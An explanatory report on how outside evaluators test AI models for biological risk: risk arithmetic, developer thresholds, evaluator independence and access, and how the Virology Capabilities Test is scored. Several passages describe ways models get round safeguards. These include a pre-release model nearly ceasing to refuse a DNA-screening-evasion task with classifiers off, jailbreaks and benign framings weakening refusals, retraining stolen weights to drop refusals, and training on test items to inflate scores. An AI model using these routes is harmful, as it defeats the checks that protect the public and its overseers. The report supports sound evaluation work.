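# Third-party evaluation of AI models for biological risk: how it is done, how results are read, and how decision-makers are briefed

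## What is being evaluated, by whom and for whom

A third-party evaluation for biological risk tests whether an AI model could help someone cause mass harm with biology. The evaluator is an organisation that neither built the model nor answers to the company that did. Evaluators mostly test the large general-purpose models of developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, often in the weeks before a release. Their findings go to the developer and, in some cases, to ministers, security officials, legislators and regulators.

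An executive about to approve a model's release, or an official who may want to restrict it, needs to know whether the model makes a biological attack materially more likely. No single test can establish this, because a test only shows what the model does when an evaluator sets it a task. The answer also depends on who would attempt an attack, what they could already do without the model, and how much more they could do with it.

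Capability is what the model can do in tests, such as answering hard questions about laboratory work or completing a multi-step computing task. Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Risk is the expected harm in the world, which depends on how many people try to cause harm, how often they succeed and how severe the consequences are when they do.

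A colour printer shows how much these can differ. Its ability to print a sharp copy of a banknote is a capability. The uplift depends on what the user already has. A forger with a good copier gains almost nothing from the printer, while someone with only a box of pencils gains a lot. The losses to shopkeepers depend on things outside the printer, such as how hard watermarked paper is to buy, whether shops check notes under a lamp, and how many people try forgery. A better printer may therefore leave those losses unchanged, or it may raise them sharply if print quality was the last obstacle.

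Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the relation as a product:

Risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H is the harm from a success, which they count in casualties. An attempt has to get through several stages, so P is a product, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the chance of passing a stage given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. If there are five stages and the chance at each is one half, an attempt succeeds about 3% of the time, and a model that guarantees success at the first stage doubles this to about 6%. If the chance at one of the later stages is instead one in a thousand, the same help still doubles the overall chance, but only from about 6 in 100,000 to about 12 in 100,000. An evaluator who measures only the first stage would get the same result in both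 cases, even though the difference between them should matter to a minister.

Anterola and colleagues give no values for N or H in biology, and they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support a numerical threshold. The evaluators are no more confident. In *SecureBio AI*, a review of their organisation's work in 2025, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) say that how test performance translates into real-world risk is an open question.

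Uplift must also be measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine the result. Many developers consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do without it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that such comparisons need a shared starting point, which is often hard to establish. A new model may offer a great deal of uplift compared with the internet of 2021 but none compared with a rival's model that has been on sale for a month. An official can use the first comparison to see how much the technology as a whole has changed the risk, while an executive can use the second to see what this one release would change.

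### Threat models

A threat model is a description of who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what route. In biology, the two most important distinctions are whether the person is a novice or an expert and whether the agent (the pathogen or toxin) is known or novel. Anterola and colleagues describe four tiers of actor, starting with the lowest: a novice with a basic scientific education and a known agent; a semi-skilled person at about master's level; a team with doctorates and laboratory access that might attempt an enhanced or novel agent; and state programmes, which they place beyond the scope of the companies' thresholds.

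Novices and experts worry evaluators for different reasons. Novices are far more numerous but start with a very low chance of success, so helping them could raise both the number of attempts and the chance that one succeeds. Experts are few, but they might make something worse than any known agent. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* covers both cases and adds that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. The expert case is no longer purely hypothetical. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists whose use of its models, in the company's own judgement, could support the development of biological weapons.

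OpenAI divides the path from intent to attack into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Anterola and colleagues observe that language models mainly help by providing information, which matters most at ideation and in part of magnification. At the other stages, the obstacles are mostly physical or involve skills that people learn in the laboratory. Most existing tests cover the informational part, and the field has no agreed way to test an AI model on the later stages, where the potential consequences are greatest. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American policy research institute, says that getting information out of a model is one small step on a long pathway. She says nobody can easily test that pathway from end to end, so her team and others rely on snapshots.

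How precisely a developer describes the attacker matters because an evaluator's assumptions about the attacker affect the score. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the published safety policies of twelve developers as they stood in April 2026. Amazon wrote of "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind of "low to medium resourced actors", while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no threat actor. The policies mostly don't define what separates medium skill from low, or what makes a group well-resourced, so an evaluator has to make her own assumptions when she designs a test. If she lets a model try a task a hundred times and counts a single success as a pass, she assumes an attacker with the time and money to sift through a hundred attempts. If she allows only five attempts, she assumes an attacker with fewer resources, and the score will differ.

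### The thresholds

Developers compare test results with capability thresholds, the preset levels of ability at which a company's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. The table summarizes the definitions that Anterola and colleagues reproduce from OpenAI and Anthropic, and shows where the latest models stood relative to the thresholds as of November 2026 (September for CB-1).

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What it would let them do | Latest models |
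|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats, measured against the tools of 2021 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reach it |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody, where the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human | GPT-6.2 models rated one level below |
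| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Claude Mythos 5.1 reaches it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (April 2026 wording, since revised) | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Make or obtain, and use, weapons with potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not reach it |

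OpenAI's definitions come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical model could open new ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026. OpenAI still used both levels in November, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with separate sections for the tests that bear on each. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards. Both GPT-6.2 models reach High in biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

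Anthropic changed its upper threshold, CB-2, during 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company conceded in its April system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already gave "significant help" to people trying to produce novel weapons, if the phrase was read literally. Anthropic held that this reading missed the danger its policy was meant to address, and signalled that it would revise the text. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, explains CB-2 as the point where a model functionally replaces rare expert talent, the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. This test is narrower than "significant help" because it depends on whether a would-be attacker still needs those experts.

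Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 was over the CB-1 threshold and short of CB-2. In November it reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the model's successor. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the AI commentator thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher result would have reversed it. The complaint is fair, because the thresholds are written in words and the test results are numbers, so a person has to decide when a result meets a threshold.

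OpenAI narrows the gap a little with indicative scores. For example, the indicative score for High on one of its knowledge tests is 80%. Infobae reported that in October 2026 the company rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for life scientists, as High after it passed such scores in three of four evaluations. OpenAI cautioned in the same document that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm.

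OpenAI's High threshold and CB-1 look similar because both concern people with modest training and known weapons. Anterola and colleagues warn that only the wording is similar, because each company decides for itself what evidence would count. Google DeepMind's single biological threshold also requires that the model's help lead to additional expected harm at severe scale. The same abilities could therefore put a model at High under OpenAI's framework but below Google DeepMind's threshold.

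Developers rarely withhold a model because it crosses a threshold. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6 only to organisations it has approved. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company sells one underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which organisations must apply to use. Anterola and colleagues account for such differences in access with a multiplier on expected harm. The multiplier is 1 for ordinary public access and below 1 when a developer vets users. It can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download and alter. So the executive's question is usually which version goes to whom.

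### The evaluators

SecureBio is the non-profit that appears most often in this field. It wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions on practical laboratory virology, along with several unpublished tests. Mueller and Donoughe report that all the leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, have cited its work in their model documentation or risk frameworks. Some developers license the tests and run them in-house. SecureBio also carries out full assessments before models are released, and in 2025 it briefed national security officials and export-control policymakers on what the results meant. RAND, another non-profit, has advised governments for longer. Guerra's team recently studied open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, and found their capabilities quite comparable to those of the leading models. Developers of open-weight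 models can no longer enforce safety controls once the weights are released.

The state institutes are younger. They include Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the British institute and two other outside organizations, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Governments also pay for outside expertise. SecureBio holds a biology research contract with CAISI and takes part in a contract to supply biological evaluations to the European Union's AI Office.

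The remaining evaluators are contractors, whom a developer or an agency hires for a defined piece of work, such as writing questions, recruiting specialists or running an exercise. The consultancy Deloitte and the scientific services firm Signature Science have worked on biology tests for Anthropic. In 2024 Deloitte bought Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that worked with OpenAI to develop the knowledge test with the 80% mark. Smaller firms keep entering the field. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exercise in which Sequitur Research used harmless stand-in organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own.

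The type of evaluator gives readers a first indication of how a result was produced. A non-profit can usually choose its own questions. A state institute reports to a government and may draw on secret government information. A contractor answers its client's question, and the client normally decides how much of the answer to publish.

### From small studies to routine assessment

Early evaluations were small. In 2023, RAND had small teams plan a notional attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with the internet alone. Its graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. Guerra, who served on a small federal team that questioned AI models about biological attacks, was uneasy at how creative, useful and confident the answers were. Meanwhile, developers were drawing up their first thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from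 December 2023, graded risk from low to critical and put chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats in one category. OpenAI has since written that models at that time were nowhere near the capabilities it now has to assess.

In 2025 developers began treating models as having reached the thresholds. Anthropic provisionally declared CB-1 crossed for Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July and, according to its *ChatGPT agent* system card, treated it as High in biology as a precaution, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. SecureBio tripled its staff that year. By the autumn of 2026 an outside assessment could run to a timetable, such as the one in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions of the model on 6 November and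 delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The evaluators found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to make such testing compulsory. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports his proposal that government agencies or licensed outside bodies should test frontier models and that regulators should have the power to block a release.

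## Independence and access: what the evaluator is allowed to test and say

Amodei's proposal has not been adopted, so an evaluator still has to negotiate the terms of testing with the company that built the model. Those terms set which version of the model the evaluator can use, for how long, and how much it can publish. They also affect how strong the evidence is, since a report of no dangerous capability means more after a month with an unrestricted model than after a week with one that refused half the questions.

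### What independence consists of

An evaluator can be legally separate from a developer and still have no say over its own tests, or no right to publish a bad result. AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, tries to cover these other parts of independence. SecureBio is a member of the forum and helped write the standard. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio explains how it applies AEF-1 and adds some rules of its own.

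Under these rules the evaluator chooses the method, but developers can still advise. Before the assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to improve elicitation (the effort to draw out a model's best performance), but SecureBio still decided how to test. Such advice is useful because the developer knows the model best and a poorly designed test can make a strong model look weak, but it becomes a problem if the evaluator has to follow it.

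SecureBio also analyses, interprets and writes up its own evidence. When it can publish, it releases a separate report alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. If the developer's system card were the only public account, the developer would choose which outside findings to include and how to describe them.

An evaluator can charge for its work and still be independent. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and it states in each public report whether the company paid. It refuses any funding that depends on the results. Mueller and Donoughe also mention a multi-year grant to SecureBio from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

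Redaction is the hardest part to agree on. SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publication, and the developer can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not a result that is merely unflattering. SecureBio also withholds information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends a similar balance, in which evaluators disclose what they tested and how but withhold the hazardous data. Whenever SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the gap materially affects its conclusions. Officials should look for that statement, because a passage removed to protect a trade secret may have contained the main evidence.

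SecureBio's remaining rules protect its tests, because a model that has been trained on the questions can score well without being more capable. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its tests, and it doesn't give developers the answers when it runs a private test for them. It reports only overall scores, so that nobody can pick out the items a model failed and train it on those. It also keeps a holdout set, a group of tasks that nobody outside the organisation has seen. If a model does much better on the shared tasks than on the holdout set, it was probably trained on the shared ones.

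### Three versions of the same model

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also run a classifier, a separate filter that reads requests and answers and blocks the hazardous ones. Turning off the classifier leaves the trained refusals in place. To remove those too, the developer has to supply a different version of the model, which evaluators call railfree or helpful-only.

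For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had access to the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model from one point in its development) under all three arrangements. The last column of the table shows how often the model refused under each arrangement on a single hazardous task, which involved getting past the checks that commercial DNA suppliers run on orders.

| Version | Classifiers | Trained refusals | Question it can answer | Requests refused |
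|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production safeguards | On | On | What help would an ordinary user get? | 100% |
| Classifiers off | Off | On | What would the model do if the filters failed? | 2.1%, then 100% after an update |
| Railfree | Off | Off | What is the model able to do? | 0% |

An executive deciding whether to sell a model to the public needs to know how the version with production safeguards behaves. The railfree version matters more for the capability thresholds and for anyone worried about theft, because a thief with the model's weights could retrain it to stop refusing. The version with classifiers off shows how much protection would remain if a user got past the classifiers by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the safeguards miss it), or if the developer turned them off for a customer it trusts.

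The versions can produce opposite results. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the railfree version set a new record on the DNA-screening task, while the safeguarded version refused to attempt it. Both results are correct, but a minister who heard only about the record might conclude that the public could use this ability, and one who heard only about the refusal might conclude that the model lacked it.

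An evaluator with only one version of a model may be unable to tell either what the model can do or how well the released product will refuse. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had turned the classifiers off, but the model still had its trained refusals. It refused so often on a set of protein-design tasks that the evaluators could say little about its ability. They also could not say how well the released product would refuse, because it would have its classifiers on.

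### From first access to public summary

After gaining access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, SecureBio tested the model on knowledge questions and multi-step computing tasks, and checked which requests it refused. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model manually.

On Friday 30 October, SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings. With the classifiers off, the model had refused only 2.1% of requests on the DNA-screening task, whereas earlier pre-release models in the same condition had refused all of them. In some runs, the new model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio accepted that this could lower the direct risk, but noted that a user might still use the same help in a harmful case.

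On 6 November OpenAI supplied updated versions, and the one with classifiers off refused every request on the task. The final report followed on 13 November and the release on 17 November, but SecureBio did not publish its summary, with a link to the full technical report, until 2 December. In the fifteen days between the release and that publication, customers and officials who wanted to know what SecureBio had found depended mainly on OpenAI's system card.

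Testing the finished product would not have exposed the fault. In the versions with production safeguards, classifiers blocked every request, which hid the fact that the underlying model had almost stopped refusing. SecureBio could see the change because OpenAI gave it a version that ordinary users never get, and because SecureBio had tested earlier models on the same task. OpenAI then had time to repair the model before anyone could buy it.

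The episode is good evidence that outside testing can change a model before release, but weaker evidence of how much safer the model became. OpenAI might have found the fault without help. The updated version refused every request in a task that OpenAI knew the earlier version had failed, which could reflect a general repair or one that covers little beyond this kind of request. Testing the model on similar tasks that OpenAI had not heard about would help show which it was.

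The length of access also affected what SecureBio could test. It had eighteen days between first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, but one week for GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April. SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra after four days and received the repair after eleven, so a week would have been long enough to find the fault but not to check the repair. Three of SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours in total talking to GPT-5.5. They found that harmless-sounding framings could sometimes weaken its refusals, but they did not test jailbreaking systematically. SecureBio concluded that it didn't know whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user.

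### Objections to testing by invitation

Critics of this arrangement object first that the developer picks its own evaluator and usually sets the scope of the work. In October 2026 Anthropic set out three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish them. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Those at the top level also have access close to an employee's. METR, a non-profit that mostly studies whether AI systems could escape human control, is at the top level. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the lowest.

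This approval rule is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own rules, since control of the wording does little if the developer can stop publication. It also falls short of Anthropic's stated standard. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company holds that an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restrictions. An evaluator at the lowest level lacks that freedom. Despite the approval rule, SecureBio has published a pilot review of the previous risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider wider access and publication rights for SecureBio after the current review.

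Sometimes the public can't tell whether an outsider has seen the evidence. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, criticizes Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of its non-public evidence about that model's chemical and biological risk. The reviewers think this matters because Anthropic's judgement rested largely on subjective evidence. They want an outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the decision, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion.

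Developers see a more limited role for outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm a company's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise, "where appropriate". On this view, the developer remains the main assessor and reasonably asks for help only where it needs it. But a developer may not know where its own testing is weak. Inviting several evaluators partly addresses this problem. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sequitur Research found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra over the previous model, while SecureBio's results were mixed. If OpenAI had invited only one of them, its executives would have heard only one of these findings.

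Short testing windows are easier to defend. An evaluator with a finished set of tests can run many of them in days, and SecureBio's most useful result on GPT-6.2 Astra came in the first week. France's evaluation institute, in advice that UK AISI also summarises, recommends that evaluators with limited time first work out which results would affect a decision. Short windows are harder to defend for open-ended questioning and attempts to break the safeguards, because a determined attacker will have far longer than a week. AEF-1 can't lengthen the window, but it does lead SecureBio to publish how long it had, which versions it used, and whether better access might have changed its judgement.

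Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill, and some on their fees. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators working without uniform rules, a lopsided balance of power and potential conflicts of interest. For example, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators who work inside a developer should have no other significant business with it.

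A developer's own staff may also become wary of talking to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, evaluators will find it harder to get candid answers from engineers who fear for their jobs.

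Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes paying evaluators from a common fund instead of having each company pay its own evaluator. All the leading developers would contribute, and the Frontier Model Forum would put in the first money. Evaluators would no longer depend on any one client, though they would still depend on the industry for funding.

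Some evidence also suggests that criticizing a developer need not end an evaluator's relationship with it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report of February 2026 did not adequately support its argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. In October Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given any outside evaluator. This is only one case, and METR is better known and harder to drop than most evaluators.

 

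No evaluator can make a developer act on what it finds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Outside evaluators have no vote on these decisions. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported in September 2026 that the trust had not asked for one.

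An evaluator's influence comes from being able to tell the developer about problems it would rather fix than see published. That was enough in the case of GPT-6.2 Astra, where the repair took a week and delayed the release little, if at all. Nobody has yet tested this influence in biology on a finding that would require months of work or force a developer to abandon a product.

### What law and pledges require

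European law goes furthest. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The code expects developers to give outside evaluators appropriate access but leaves open what this means in practice.

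The European Commission also has the power to evaluate models itself. The Act mentions access through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model, and through further technical means such as source code. Draft rules from April 2026 specify those means. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, welcomed the draft because it covers the model's weights, the computers that host it, and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. This goes well beyond the model versions that OpenAI gave SecureBio. Under a contract with the AI Office, SecureBio will provide biological tests that the Commission can use with such access. The three-year project includes measuring how human experts perform on the tests, according to SecureBio (2026).

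California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage risk, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. An outside evaluation is therefore easier to enforce if the developer has clearly promised one in its framework, but few promises are that clear. Stelling and colleagues examined the frameworks of twelve companies and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, and that it was often unclear who had the final say. They add that it is also unclear what counts as a violation under the California law.

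The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. CNBC noted that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open. The White House also runs a voluntary review of new models. GPT-6 Astra went through it before its September release, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said officials asked for no changes to the company's safety measures (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*).

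Earlier that month, Anthropic and OpenAI had made a more specific pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Anthropic began in October. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication, and METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

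OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the projects are short, the evaluators can speak only to certain staff, and METR's first assignment is narrower than the one it had proposed. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the projects but doesn't accept that they fulfil Altman's pledge. All four projects deal with how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. None deals with biology, so SecureBio and other biological evaluators still work under separate and more limited arrangements.

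## How the tests are built and scored

SecureBio's assessments combine fixed questions, longer tasks that the model does with software tools, and conversations with specialists. The fixed questions have the longest record, and their scores are the easiest to misread.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a knowledge benchmark, a fixed set of questions with scored answers. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the test is meant to measure troubleshooting, which ordinary exams mostly miss. Much laboratory work consists of looking at an ambiguous result, guessing what went wrong and deciding what to change, and people learn this more from colleagues than from textbooks. Each question therefore describes a situation in a virology laboratory, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

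SecureBio recruited virologists, some by email and many at a conference. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was nearly six years. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, with writers and reviewers anonymous to each other. Next, people from outside the field tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio discarded every question they could solve. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text alone.

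The web-search filter makes the test more relevant to misuse, because a model adds little if it only repeats what a novice could quickly find online. SecureBio also left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. The remaining methods are routine in laboratories, so a VCT score is at most indirect evidence of danger.

In the form SecureBio uses for scoring, each question comes with a list of statements, and the model has to select every correct one and no others. An answer that finds two out of three correct statements gets no credit. This makes guessing almost useless. With five statements, each of which can be selected or not, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 20% on an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options. The rule also fits the subject, since a researcher who corrects one of two faults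 usually still has a failed experiment.

The same rule makes everyone's score look low. If mistakes are independent, someone who judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time will get the whole question right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). At 74% per statement, that falls to about 22%.

That last figure is close to what the experts scored. SecureBio matched each virologist's questions to the specialities they had named, so that nobody had to answer questions about methods they had never used. With access to the internet, they averaged 22.1%, or 21.6% in a chart that SecureBio published in December 2026. A single misjudged statement is enough to fail a question, and the questions cover the points where their writers think a colleague is most likely to get stuck, so the score doesn't mean that virologists are mistaken about four-fifths of their own field.

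SecureBio was surprised by how low the virologists' average was. Its explanation is that each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, and one virologist working alone often doesn't reach that consensus. A language model has read papers, patents and forum posts by hundreds of specialists, so it may be better placed to reproduce a consensus, much like a researcher who can ask ten colleagues.

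The VCT team noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key. The models may share a mistake, or the key may be wrong, and it is hard to find someone qualified to judge once the models outscore the people who wrote the key. Older biology tests had the same problem. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models on eight tests and found that scores on some of them levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that some of the questions are faulty. A perfect virologist might therefore score below 100% on VCT, though how far below is unknown.

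### What the expert percentile means

SecureBio also reports how a model ranks among the experts. It compares the model with each expert on the questions that expert answered, then counts how many experts the model beat. Each expert answered a different set, so comparing their scores with the model's score on all 322 questions would underrate experts whose specialities had harder questions.

Here is an invented example with five experts who answered twenty questions each.

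| Expert | Expert's correct answers | Model's correct answers on the same questions | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 11 | Yes |
| B | 4 | 13 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 12 | Yes |
| D | 3 | 14 | Yes |
| E | 11 | 10 | No |

The model beats four of the five experts, which puts it at the 80th percentile. It answered 60 of the 100 questions correctly, while the experts averaged 25%. If the next version gets two more of E's questions right and two more of D's wrong, it will still answer 60 correctly, but it will beat all five experts and reach the 100th percentile.

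GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to reach the 100th percentile on VCT, and the second from any developer, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered only 52.0% of the questions correctly, according to SecureBio. Decision-makers should ask for the percentile and the score together, because a minister who hears only "100th percentile" may well imagine a model that is nearly always right.

The percentile also depends on who took the test. In a small group of experts, one unusually good or lucky person can change it a lot, and so can an expert who answered only a few questions. On a different SecureBio test, GPT-5.5 was listed at the 100th percentile even though one expert had scored higher, because that expert had answered only two questions. Percentiles also can't distinguish between models that outscore every expert. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did so on VCT, so only their raw scores show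 any difference between them.

### How the scores have risen

SecureBio's published results trace the rise on VCT over about two years.

| Model | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

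Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored at the 75th percentile of the experts and OpenAI's o3 at the 94th. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. Nobody knew this at the time because SecureBio didn't publish the test until April 2025. By then, models that outperformed the typical virologist on these questions had been in public use for more than a year, which is a good argument for having tests ready before a model is released.

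Justen found a similar rise over a longer period. The best score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled among models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Telling a model to reason step by step made little difference across the eight benchmarks overall, but models with a built-in extended reasoning mode usually did better when it was on. A score therefore depends partly on how long the evaluator lets the model reason.

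Small differences between models deserve less attention than the overall trend. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points. If the 322 questions are treated as a random sample of all the questions virologists might have written, the standard error is about 2.8 points. SecureBio's much smaller margin can only describe how much the score varies when it reruns the same questions, which it does at least ten times, and not how much the score would vary with different questions. Two models that answer the same 322 questions can be compared more precisely than the standard error suggests, since the choice of questions affects both scores. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of about three points over GPT-6 Astra is no larger than the spread among the versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested, which scored between about 59% and 62%.

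Comparing scores is even riskier when they come from different developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' published reports against a list of what a reader needs to know about a test, and found that developers sometimes report the same benchmark, such as VCT, in different ways. The report on o3 fully or partly met only 8 of the 22 applicable items for one set of long-form questions on biological risk. SecureBio now tests models from nine companies under identical settings and publishes the results on a public dashboard. The dashboard is a better source than the companies' system cards for a decision-maker comparing models from different companies.

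### Why SecureBio made a second version

In July 2026 SecureBio released VCT-v2, which it describes as more resistant to shortcuts, or ways to reach the right answer without the skill the test is supposed to measure. For example, someone could pass a driving theory test without knowing the rules of the road if they noticed that the longest option is usually correct. Language models are very good at picking up such patterns. A score that relies on them overstates how much the model could help someone with a real failed experiment, which doesn't come with a list of statements to search for clues.

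The new version, VCT-v2, has 279 questions, 107 text-only and 172 with images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the American company Reflection AI's tests of its own open-weight model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions. If shortcuts had produced much of its original score, it should have scored lower on VCT-v2, unless the new questions are also easier. Expert scores give no sign that they are, since Reflection AI reports an expert average of 21.1% on the text-only part of VCT-v2, close to the 22.1% on the original. This comparison is rough because the first figure covers only text questions, but together the results suggest that most of the model's score on the original test reflects knowledge of virology.

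### Molecular biology, dangerous pathogens and rare knowledge

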